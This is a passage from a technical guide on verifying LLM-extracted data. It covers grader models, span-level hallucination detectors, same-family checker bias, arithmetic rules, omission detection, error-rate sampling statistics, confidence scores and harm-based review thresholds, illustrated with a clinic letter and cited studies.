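A second model can also correct extracted values instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Han and Jalagam (2025) tested this on contracts in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*. Both work for Box, which sells document extraction. The second model received the extracted values and the same contract text and list of fields as the extractor. It scored each value and proposed a replacement if it found a mistake.

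| | Extractor matches reference | Grader matches reference | Grader agrees with extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 73.3% | 80.5% | 86.3% |
| Hard cases | 61.1% | 76.6% | 78.4% |

If each comparison was a simple match or mismatch, the grader changed 13.7% of the values overall, for a net gain of 7.2 points. In that case, at least 53% of its changes corrected an error, and it made a correct value wrong in at most about 3 of every 100 values. Han and Jalagam do not explain how they chose the hard cases.

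These results are compatible with the failures in the legal study. The grader had the whole input and could look for a better answer, whereas Verma's judges had one page and had to accept or reject it. The extractor also made many mistakes, which left much to improve. The study did not compare the grader with a second run of the extractor that had not seen the first answers, so some of the gain may come from making a second attempt.

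A correction is also a generated value, so it can be unfaithful in the same ways as the original. The grader should supply a quotation for each change, and the program should run the same checks on the new value.

### Detectors that mark the unsupported words

An accept-or-reject verdict works for a date or a dose. For a longer field, such as a summary of a contract's termination terms, it helps to know which words the quoted passage doesn't support. A span-level detector marks those words in the answer. If the passage supports everything in "ramipril 25 mg daily" except the number, the detector should mark only "25".

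In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained such detectors on computer code, programming tool output and structured documents, as well as ordinary text. To create examples, they had a language model propose small errors to insert into correct answers, such as a changed number or an invented function name. A program then made each change and recorded its exact position.

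They scored the detectors by how many characters the marked text shared with the text that was truly unsupported. If a detector marks "25 mg" when only "25" is wrong, two of the five characters are correctly marked, so precision is 40%, recall is 100% and F1 is 57%. A detector with a moderate score can therefore still point a reviewer to the right place. The table compares their main detector, a tuned version of the small model Qwen3.5-2B, with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that was given only instructions.

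| Source | Tuned 2B model, span F1 | gpt-oss-120b, span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.602 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.331 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.602 |
| Software guides | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.658 |

The tuned model scored 0.689 across all sources, including two older benchmarks. On code, an earlier detector trained on ordinary text scored 0.17, and no untuned judge scored above 0.22, even with instructions written for code. The judges marked far too much as unsupported, often because correct new code did not appear in the repository. An untuned judge might make a similar mistake with a normalised date.

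Part of the tuned model's advantage comes from training on the same kind of artificial errors used in the test. On RAGTruth, where people marked real errors made by language models, the tuned model's span F1 was only 0.574. For the code test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged doubtful labels, and Kovács and colleagues made the final decisions. The labels of the other new sources had only automated checks.

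The code test also shows that F1 can be misleading. MiniCheck-7B, a detector that judges whole answers, had an F1 of 0.67, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. Half of the answers contained an error, so a program that flagged every answer would get the same scores.

### Checkers from the same model family

A checker removes fewer errors if it misreads the document in the same way as the extractor. Suppose an extractor makes 500 errors and a checker misses 15% of them, leaving 75. If the checker shares the misreading that caused 150 of the errors, it misses all 150 plus 15% of the other 350, leaving about 200.

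Models from one family often share training data and methods, so they are likely to share some misreadings. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired models that solved problems with models that checked the solutions. Checkers were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and they accepted more wrong solutions when the two models were more similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model grading others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

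A lenient checker, which accepts most answers from any model, could produce some of these results. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, addresses this by using only answers known to be wrong. Six models each judged the wrong answers of all six. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the study still found that models tended to favour their own errors. Possible causes include shared blind spots and a familiar style of answer.

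Using a second model from a different family helps, but the two models' errors may still be correlated. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one set of benchmarks, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, they would agree 33% of the time by chance. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

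In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the same work, and their mistakes overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. One checker can therefore often catch what another misses. Reviews by the same model also differ. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, pairs of such reviews had 52.2% of their combined findings in common.

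None of these studies tested information extraction, so the size of the effect on forms is unknown. It may have influenced the SafePassage scores, since the GPT-4.1 judge and five of the nine extractors came from OpenAI. A checker from another company is a sensible precaution, and a developer can measure the benefit by running it and a same-company checker on the same planted errors.

### Rules that need no model

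Some errors are easier to catch with arithmetic than with language. For the clinic letter, a program could apply these rules:

- **Range:** a daily dose of ramipril should not exceed 10 mg, the usual maximum.
- **Unit:** a dose should be in milligrams or micrograms, not millilitres.
- **Date order:** the start date of a current drug should not be later than the visit.
- **Consistency:** the same drug should not be both current and stopped.

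The range rule catches the 25 mg dose. The consistency rule catches amlodipine wrongly entered as the current drug, but only if the model also correctly entered it as the stopped drug. On an invoice, the items should add up to the total.

Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, used such rules to build a database of solar cells from research papers. Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the values, and a program then searched the paper for each number. It allowed for changes of format, so an efficiency of 21.3% could match "21.3", "21%" or "0.213", and 0.548 volts could match "548" millivolts. The program removed any value it could not match.

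Finding the number does not show which solar cell it belongs to, and many papers describe several. The program therefore also used a formula that links four of the values. Under standard light, with current density in milliamperes per square centimetre, voltage in volts and the other two values in percent, it is

> efficiency = current density × voltage × fill factor ÷ 100

The fill factor is a cell's maximum power divided by the product of its maximum current and voltage. Suppose a paper reports a current density of 24.0, a voltage of 1.12, a fill factor of 79% and an efficiency of 21.3%. The formula gives 21.2%, which is within the allowed difference of 0.2 percentage points. If the model takes a voltage of 1.05 from another cell in the same paper, a text search would still accept it, but the formula gives 19.9%, so the program discards the entry.

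Shabih and colleagues report that 99.6% of the model's entries satisfy the formula, compared with 82.2% of entries people had collected for an older database. This does not show that the model was more accurate, because the program had already discarded entries that failed. Some human entries also failed because they were averages over several cells, which need not fit the formula exactly.

The program also rejected voltages of 1.56 or more and efficiencies of 27.5% or more, mainly to exclude other types of solar cell. Limits like these need regular review, since a record-breaking cell could exceed them.

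A rule tests whether a value is plausible, not whether the document supports it. If the letter itself gives 25 mg by mistake, the range rule will flag that value even though the model extracted it faithfully. The program should therefore keep flagged values, mark them and show a reviewer the passage each one came from.

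## Finding omissions and measuring the error rate

Text searches and entailment models can only check a value that the model returned. If the model leaves amlodipine out of "stopped drug", there is no quotation to search for and no sentence to test, so the form passes both checks. A person or program has to reread the letter to find what is missing from the form.

### Why a system that answers less can look more faithful

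Suppose 100 letters each name one stopped drug. One system returns 60 drugs, of which 59 are right, and another returns 98, of which 93 are right. The first system has higher precision (98% against 95%), although it missed 41 drugs and the second missed only 7. The first system's recall is 59%, against 93% for the second, and its F1 is 74%, against 94%.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, found the same conflict in real models. Six models used timing data to explain decisions in Formula 1 racing, such as when to change tyres. A program could work out from the data which facts each explanation should contain, so Santillana could measure recall as well as precision. The table shows results for two of the models, in percent.

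| Language | Grok 4.3: precision | Recall | F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 89.7 | 73.0 | 80.5 |
| Spanish | 90.1 | 71.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 83.2 | 81.7 |
| Portuguese | 88.7 | 46.2 | 60.8 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 82.9 |

In each language, one of these two models had the highest precision of the six and the other had the highest F1. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision and the lowest F1. It led GPT-5.5 in precision by only 0.1 points, but it stated little more than half as many of the relevant facts as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were writing explanations rather than filling in forms, but precision does not measure omissions in either task.

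When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall in English fell from 60% to 47%. The size of the fall is uncertain because a content filter blocked about a third of the English inputs for two of the models. Santillana also warns that a failed call to the scoring model can silently count as zero recall. This error once reversed a ranking until a second scoring run corrected it.

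### Ways to find missing values

Asking a second model whether anything is missing works badly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes written from transcripts of consultations. They made flawed copies of accurate notes by removing, adding or altering one fact. They then asked a GPT model to judge each flawed copy and its original separately, using eight designs.

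The judge rated the flawed note below the original in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. In practice there is no original to compare with. Without one, the best design that gave a score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. The judge ran without extended reasoning, so a slower and more expensive check might do better.

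Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. Another, which did everything in a single request, flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively. Both versions still missed most notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues chose the thresholds for both after seeing the data, so these results may slightly overstate performance.

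A schema already lists what to look for. For each null, a program can prompt the model with a specific question, such as "Does the letter name a drug that the patient has stopped taking?", and request a quotation if the answer is yes. Any recovered value then goes through the usual checks. The method is weaker for a list of drugs or invoice lines, because the schema does not give the number of entries.

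A second extraction of a list can find items that the first one missed. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, asked four now-superseded models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list components such as sensors in patents. They worded each request for the complete list differently, and a program combined the answers.

| Requests combined | Recall | Precision |
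|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 16.9% |

One request missed 34.4% of the components. If the misses were independent, two requests would both miss 11.8% (0.344²) and four would all miss 1.4%. The actual figures were 12.2% and 7.9%. The second request helped about as much as expected under independence, but some components were hard to find however the question was worded.

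Precision fell because the combined list included every wrong item and counted two names for the same sensor as two items. Chen and Fleming then had the model vote four times on each candidate. This raised precision to 73.8% but lowered recall to 81.4%, since the votes rejected some genuine components. Both figures were still better than those from a single request.

Some omissions can be found without a model. If a schedule numbers its rows from 1 to 240 and the output has 212, then 28 are missing. If an invoice gives a total of £1,240 and the extracted lines add up to £1,090, a reviewer can look for a missing line of £150, although a misread amount could cause the same gap. For the clinic letter, a program could search the text for every name in a drug catalogue and flag any it finds that are missing from the form, which would include amlodipine.

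None of these methods catches everything, so someone also needs to read a sample of documents in full, though readers miss things too. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions and false statements at similar rates.

### Missing rows in long documents

The July 2026 *ExtractBench*, from the company LlamaIndex, shows how large omissions can be. It contains 370 business documents (4,869 pages) and tested 14 systems in June and July 2026. The table gives the F1 for extracted values, in percent.

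| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | Over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 69.8 | 27.9 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 |

On the long documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 26.5%. Under this benchmark's rules, only missing or extra records can make the two figures differ, because an error in a single field lowers both. Gemini was mostly right about the rows it returned but omitted most of the rows it should have returned. Checking only the returned values would not reveal these omissions.

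Gemini had to produce its answer in one call, whereas Claude Code and Codex could write and run programs to read long tables, so the comparison is partly between ways of working rather than between models. It also covers only 20 long documents. A system that returned nothing for a document scored zero, but this can't explain most of Gemini's fall. If those zeros also count towards precision, Gemini's average precision of 83.7% means it returned nothing for at most three of the 20 documents.

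*ExtractBench* also scores whether a system can show where it found a value. The best word-level score, which requires a correct value and a box around the right words, was 46.4%. The best page-level score, which requires a correct value and the right page, was 84.9%. Gemini, Claude Code and Codex scored zero on both because they do not return positions by default, so these scores do not show whether they could if asked.

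LlamaIndex's product, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, came first overall for values and for both kinds of location. The company also chose the documents, wrote the schemas and configured the competing systems. For many of the real documents, the answer key consists of values that several extraction systems agreed on, and a reviewer settled disagreements. If all those systems made the same error, it would be in the key. The drop in scores on long documents is more convincing than the ranking because it comes from comparing each system with itself.

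### A procedure for counting errors

An organisation can't rely on a published benchmark to predict the error rate on its own documents. It can measure that rate in six steps:

1. Fix the model, schema and prompts, so that the test measures the system that will run.
2. Draw documents at random from the collection the system will process.
3. Have two people fill in the form for each document without seeing the model's answers.
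4. Have a third person settle their differences by rereading the document.
5. Compare the model's output with the agreed answers.
6. Count unsupported values, wrong values and omissions separately.

Random sampling matters because documents that people pick tend to be tidy or memorable. But a random sample can leave out rare types. If a collection has the same mix of lengths as *ExtractBench*, a random sample of 100 documents will contain only about five with more than 50 pages. It is then better to sample long and short documents separately, report both error rates, and weight each by its group's share of the collection for an overall rate.

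The third step prevents the model's answers from influencing the answer key. A reader who sees a nearly complete form has little reason to look for what is missing. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used two small Gemini models to turn 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables. Three doctors checked a sample with the text and the model's output side by side. This is faster than filling in each form from scratch, but the doctors may have overlooked some omissions.

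Each kind of error needs its own denominator. Suppose a model is tested on extracting six fields from each of 200 letters. The letters contain values for 900 of the 1,200 fields and no value for the other 300.

| Error | Count | Counted among | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported value in a blank field | 6 | 300 fields that the letters leave blank | 2.0% |
| Wrong value | 12 | 882 fields with a value in both the letter and the form | 1.4% |
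| Omission | 18 | 900 fields with a value in the letter | 2.0% |

The same six unsupported values are 0.7% of the 888 values the model returned and 0.5% of all 1,200 fields. Published rates also use different denominators. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) divides unsupported values by all returned values. *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs* divides them by all 38 fields for each sensor, whether or not the source paper gives a value. Its median rate of 2.63% is one field in 38. If the source paper gave no value for ten of those fields, that one error would be a rate of 10% among the ten.

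Definitions of hallucination also vary. *ConstructCIE* (2026), a dataset of construction accident reports, counts an extracted passage as a hallucination only if it matches no text in the report. By that rule, amlodipine under "current drug" would not count as a hallucination. In *HUGO-CS* (2026), a study of research papers on a metal-coating process, many experiments that seemed invented were real measurements placed in the wrong groups. Recording the cause of each error helps a developer decide whether to change the schema or the model.

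Failed outputs should stay in the count. Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, recorded a failed extraction as "not reported", which counts as an error if the pathology report gives the result but as a correct answer if it doesn't. A separate category for failures avoids counting them as correct.

### What a sample can show

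A test that finds no errors does not show that there are none. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent values would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

When a tester finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of values checked. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 values without an error. If the tester finds one error, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 470 values instead of 300.

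When there are some errors, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates:

> [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of values and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Six errors in 200 values give an observed rate of 3% and an interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. In a collection of 100,000 values, that means about 1,400 to 6,400 errors. The interval is too wide to distinguish this system from one with an observed rate of 2%.

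A tester can choose the sample size in advance with a simpler formula:

> n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ (margin of error)²

Schwethelm and colleagues assumed an accuracy of 80% and wanted a margin of 6 percentage points, which gives a sample size of 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.06², or 171. They applied this sample size to discharge summaries rather than to the individual items in them. Halving the margin would require a sample four times as large.

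### Errors cluster within documents

These formulas assume that one error does not make another more likely, but within a document it often does. If a model stops halfway through a table, it loses every later row, and if it misreads a column heading, it can get the whole column wrong. Ten values from one letter therefore provide less information about the error rate than one value from each of ten letters.

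A standard formula converts the number of values into an equivalent number of independent ones:

> effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of values per document and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same document, usually between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (all values right or all wrong). Suppose 300 values come from 50 letters with six fields each. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 values count as 150 independent ones, and finding no errors gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 2% instead of 1%. If ρ is 1, they count as only 50, and the bound is 5.8%.

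If the sample contains enough errors, the cluster bootstrap can give a range for the error rate without requiring ρ. For a sample of 171 documents, a computer draws 171 whole documents at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and calculates their error rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The method fails when the sample has no errors, because every resample then has none either.

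Schwethelm and colleagues resampled whole cases 10,000 times. For physical examinations, the doctors made 3,715 judgements and the accuracy was 95.2%. Treating the judgements as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, but resampling whole cases gave 1.8. On that comparison, the 3,715 judgements gave about as much precision as 520 independent ones. Some of the difference arises because two doctors judged the same items in 50 of the cases.

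Jain and colleagues also resampled whole reports, but separately for each of three biomarkers. Each report contributed only one value to each analysis, so clustering could not affect the results. Clustering would matter if they combined the biomarkers into one accuracy figure.

Accuracy per document can be much lower than accuracy per item. In the discharge summaries, 95.2% of past medical history items were correct, but only 72.8% of the cases had no error in that section. A researcher counting diagnoses across many patients may care more about the first figure, while a doctor treating one patient needs the second.

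### Errors in the reference data

A mistake in the answer key can make a correct answer look wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time and the key is right 92.5% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right in about 88% of cases, so the measured score would understate the model's accuracy by about seven points.

In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) found a similar error rate in routine hospital data. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, to fill in 61 fields about prostate cancer patients from German medical notes. A medical physicist checked the routine entries for the ten test patients and found that about 7.5% needed correction. The model matched the corrected entries in 83.8% of fields, so errors in the routine data do not explain the remaining 16%.

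The routine data caused more trouble in the larger set of 90 patients used to develop the prompts, where the team corrected only some entries. In one date field, the model appeared to invent a value in 24 cases where the database had none. In 23 of these cases, the notes contained a date that staff had not entered, and the model's date was correct in 14 of those.

Omissions can be widespread in reference documents. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. A doctor may have good reason to leave a fact out of a note, but an evaluator who treats the note as complete will count it as an error when a model correctly includes that fact.

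Correcting the answer key can introduce a different bias. If reviewers recheck only the fields where the model and the key disagree, they will find cases where the model was right but miss those where both made the same error, so the corrected key will favour the model. Rechecking a random sample of the matching fields as well gives an estimate of how many shared errors remain.

### Why clinical accuracy figures are hard to compare

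*Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores than Nachbar and colleagues did. Zhao's team used Qwen3 to extract four descriptions of anatomy from the notes of children awaiting surgery, and one engineer checked 500 random cases.

| | Radiation-oncology forms | Urology notes | Discharge summaries |
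|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Nachbar and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Schwethelm and colleagues |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Test sample | 36 notes from 10 patients | 500 cases | 171 cases per section |
| Result | 83.8% of fields match | 93.4% to 99.6% by field | 92.2% to 99.8% by section |

The gap between the first two results does not show that Qwen3 is the better extractor, because the forms and the scoring differ. The radiation-oncology forms contain many dates, which the notes often give in several places or only in part, whereas the urology fields can repeat the notes' wording. Zhao and colleagues gave an answer 0% if it contained anything false or fabricated, and partial credit if it was incomplete. An average of 93.4% could therefore mean that 6.6% of the answers were fabricated, or that 13% were half complete and none fabricated.

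Schwethelm and colleagues left out 992 judgements that the doctors marked as ambiguous, 7.2% of the total. In the section on discharge medications, the share was 24.2%, largely because one doctor used this label whenever the note did not give a drug's strength. The 97.2% accuracy for that section therefore covers only about three-quarters of its judgements.

Separate error counts are more informative than a single accuracy figure. Across 13,744 judgements, Schwethelm and colleagues recorded 231 omissions, 157 wrong details (such as a dose or category), 42 changes of clinical meaning and 14 fabrications. In one fabrication, the model turned "Stents x2" into coronary artery stents, although the note did not give their location.

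Other 2026 research found far more omissions than fabrications. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 left out 67 pieces of information that experts had included in their answers about cancer research papers, but stated nothing false. It also gave 62 correct pieces of information that the experts had left out, so the experts' answers were also incomplete. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, 83.4% of ChatGPT-4o's errors on study outcomes were missing data and 4.5% were fabricated data. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they do not show how often the model omitted or fabricated data.

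The 14 fabrications in the discharge summaries are 0.1% of the judgements, but most of the judgements concerned items that the summaries did contain. The study does not count the blank fields, so it does not give the rate at which the models fill them.

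## Choosing which answers a person should check

A collection's error rate doesn't show which values are wrong, and checking every value by hand would use up most of the time that extraction saves. Many systems therefore give each value a confidence score, automatically accept values above a threshold and send the rest to a reviewer. The share they accept automatically is called coverage. A higher threshold usually makes the accepted values more accurate but lowers coverage and gives reviewers more work.

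A reviewer should check any value that fails a text search, an entailment check or an arithmetic rule, whatever its score. The score is for ranking the values that pass.

### Signals of confidence

A confidence score can draw on four main signals:

- **Token probability:** the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the value, often averaged into one number.
- **Stated confidence:** a rating, such as 90 out of 100, that the model writes when asked how sure it is.
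- **Agreement between repeated runs:** how often the model returns the same value for the same request. The runs can differ because the program samples tokens instead of always taking the likeliest one.
- **Agreement between differently framed readings:** whether two different requests about the same document produce the same value.

A high token probability means that the model was likely to produce that wording, but the document may not support it. Suppose a form doesn't allow null and the model writes "No known allergies" for Ms Okafor, with probabilities of 60%, 98% and 99% for the three words. The probability of the whole phrase is 58%, but the average over the words is 86%. The average is high because "allergies" almost always follows "No known" in medical text, whatever this letter contains.

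A supported answer can also score low. If the model splits its probability between "2.5 mg daily" (50%), "2.5 mg once daily" (30%) and "2.5 mg every day" (15%), the dose has a total probability of 95%, but the wording the model outputs has a probability of only 50%. Conversely, a model that copies a text-recognition error can give a wrong dose a probability close to 100%.

### ExtractConf

In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026), who works for the software company Perfios, compared these signals on scanned business invoices and combined several of them in a system called ExtractConf. The extractor was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. It got 26.6% of the fields wrong.

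ExtractConf prompts GPT-4o twice for each invoice. The first prompt is for the value of a named field, which encourages the model to supply one even if the invoice leaves the field blank. The second is to scan the page and list the values it finds, which makes the model more likely to miss inconspicuous ones. If the first prompt produces a tax number and the second doesn't, the number is doubtful. Repeating the first prompt might only produce the same invented number.

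The system then takes 40 measurements for each field, including the token probabilities, whether the two readings agree, how far apart on the page they place the value, and how clearly a text-recognition program could read that area. Kumar trained a classifier on 1,072 fields to turn these measurements into a score, and tested it on another 267.

The main measure is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each score threshold, the curve plots the share of correct values above it against the share of wrong values above it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

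| Score | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier using only agreement between the two readings | 0.828 |
| Classifier using only token probabilities and related measures | 0.880 |
| Classifier using only text recognition | 0.896 |
| Classifier using everything except the second reading | 0.911 |
| Classifier using everything | 0.928 |

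Every field, including all the wrong ones, passed a threshold of 0.5 on both stated confidence and average token probability. Repeated runs did little better, partly because five runs can produce only a few different scores.

Most of the improvement came from training a classifier. The second reading raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.928, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of 267 fields. The measurements from text recognition were the best single group, which makes sense for scanned invoices, but they would not help with a typed letter.

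Kumar also reports that the top confidence band has 99.1% accuracy and covers 80% of the fields, but these figures cannot both be right. About 196 of the 267 test fields were correct, so even a perfect ranking would reach only 92% accuracy at 80% coverage. If the 99.1% comes from the test set, the band must contain 106 to 117 fields with one error, which is 40% to 44% coverage. With so few fields, the band's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 95%.

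### When two models agree

Another way to get a second reading is to use a different model. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro eight papers about repeat knee surgery in young patients, with 48 fields per paper. The models gave the same fully or partly correct answer in 342 of the 384 fields. Both were fully correct in 315, so a reviewer who checked only disagreements would miss about 27 shared answers that were incomplete.

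The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in its results table add up to 339 of 384 fields, or 88.3%. In the other 45, neither model was fully correct, so a reviewer could not simply choose between their answers and would have to return to the source paper.

### Scores on unfamiliar documents

A score can rank values well and still be misleading as a probability. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual accuracy, so that, for example, about 90% of the values that score 0.9 are correct. ExtractConf's scores differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Kumar then adjusted them using labelled examples, which reduced the gap to about 3 points. On receipts, which the classifier had not seen in training, the gap was 24 points before a similar adjustment.

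In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a threshold when the documents change. They work for the company Quantiphi and built the system they tested. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values, and a small model marked where each one appeared on the page. VERDICT scores the value and the location separately because either can be wrong on its own. For example, a dose of 2.5 mg may be correct while the marked 2.5 mg belongs to another drug.

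The table shows the results of accepting values that scored at least 0.90.

| Documents | Accuracy of all values | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types used in training | 60.0% | 45% | 94.5% |
| Shareholder notices | 77.2% | 34% | 81.9% |
| Foreign-agent registrations | 86.4% | 16% | 97.7% |

On the shareholder notices, 18.1% of the accepted values were wrong, compared with 5.5% on familiar documents. The errors include some differences in format, so the share of faithful values may be higher than these figures suggest.

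Labelling about 120 fields from the new documents raised the AUC of the location scores from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registrations. Token probability did badly here too. In three of six tests, ranking locations by the average probability of their coordinates was worse than ranking them at random.

AUC also needs to be read together with coverage. Before training, the small model located only 1.9% of the values in the shareholder notices correctly. The location scores had an AUC of 0.980 because nearly all the scores were low and nearly all the locations were wrong. However, the system could accept only 1% of the fields.

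### How many errors remain after review

Suppose a collection of 10,000 values contains 300 errors, and 70% of them (210) are among the 2,000 least certain values. If reviewers check those 2,000 and correct every error, 90 errors remain among the other 8,000, a rate of about 1.1%. If they checked 2,000 values chosen at random instead of by certainty score, they would find only about 60 errors.

Reviewers also miss errors. If m is the share they miss, the number remaining is

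> 300 × [1 − 0.7 × (1 − m)]

| Errors that reviewers miss | Left in reviewed values | Left in accepted values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 20% | 42 | 90 | 132 |
| 40% | 84 | 90 | 174 |
| 60% | 126 | 90 | 216 |

If a person reviewed all 10,000 values and missed 60% of the errors, 180 errors would remain. Reviewing only a fifth of the values and missing 40% of the errors in that fifth would leave slightly fewer, for far less work.

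*EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts results from clinical trials and directs reviewers to values on which its agents disagree. It estimates the reviewers' workload by assuming that they correct every error they inspect, and acknowledges that this gives an upper limit on accuracy, not a measurement.

A high miss rate is realistic, especially when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed a larger share of the targets as targets became less common. In one experiment, they missed more than half when 10% of the examples were targets. The proportion is similar in the example above, where 10.5% of the values under review are wrong. An organisation can measure its own miss rate by planting known errors among the values for review and removing them afterwards.

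Real extraction projects also show that errors remain after human checking. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods in six systematic reviews, which combine the results of published studies. In one, a person checked values extracted by Claude models that have since been replaced, and in the other, people did all the work. Incorrect data remained in 9.0% of the AI-assisted cases and 11.0% of the human-only cases. Missed items were the most common error with both methods, and about 99% of the values each method returned were correct.

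### Setting thresholds by harm

A wrong dose can injure a patient, while a wrong visit date may only delay a letter, so one threshold for every field makes little sense. In principle, a value needs review when the expected harm that the reviewer would prevent exceeds the cost of the review:

> (1 − p) × H × (1 − m) > R

Here p is the probability that the value is correct, H is the cost of an error, m is the share of errors that reviewers miss and R is the cost of checking one value. Rearranging gives the threshold below which a value should go to a reviewer:

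> threshold = 1 − R ÷ [H × (1 − m)]

Suppose a check costs £0.50 and reviewers miss 20% of errors. If a wrong visit date costs £5 on average, a check is worthwhile when the probability that the date is correct is below 87.5%. If a wrong dose costs £500, the threshold rises to almost 99.9%. Few organisations have enough labelled data to tell whether a score corresponds to a 99.9% or a 99% probability of being correct, so in practice a person should check every dose.

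Gosmar and Zenezini (2026), in *MADP*, describe an invoice system in commercial use whose thresholds, typically between 80% and 90%, depend on the importance of the field, the type of document, the reliability of the supplier and the organisation's tolerance for risk. Gosmar works for Tesisquare, a company that processes such documents. The system also raises a value's score to near certainty when the arithmetic is consistent, for example when the subtotal and tax add up to the total. This is a reasonable check for misread digits, but the numbers can also add up when they all come from the wrong invoice.

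For fields where errors would do the most harm, a person can enter the value from the document without seeing the model's answer, and a program can flag any difference between the two. This resembles double data entry, a long-standing method in clinical research. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* says that earlier work found double entry far better than checking entries by eye.

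*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* pooled results from 84 papers and found error rates of 0.29% of fields for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. The rate was 6.57% when people had to find and interpret the information in medical records. Extracting information from a letter is closer to that harder task, so when the person and the model disagree, either could be wrong.

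### Showing an answer to a reviewer

The review screen should show the field's description and value beside the document, with the supporting passage highlighted in the text. Confidence scores for individual fields help a reviewer go straight to the doubtful ones. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) argues for these scores on forms with 20 or more fields, where a low score for the whole form doesn't show which value is wrong.

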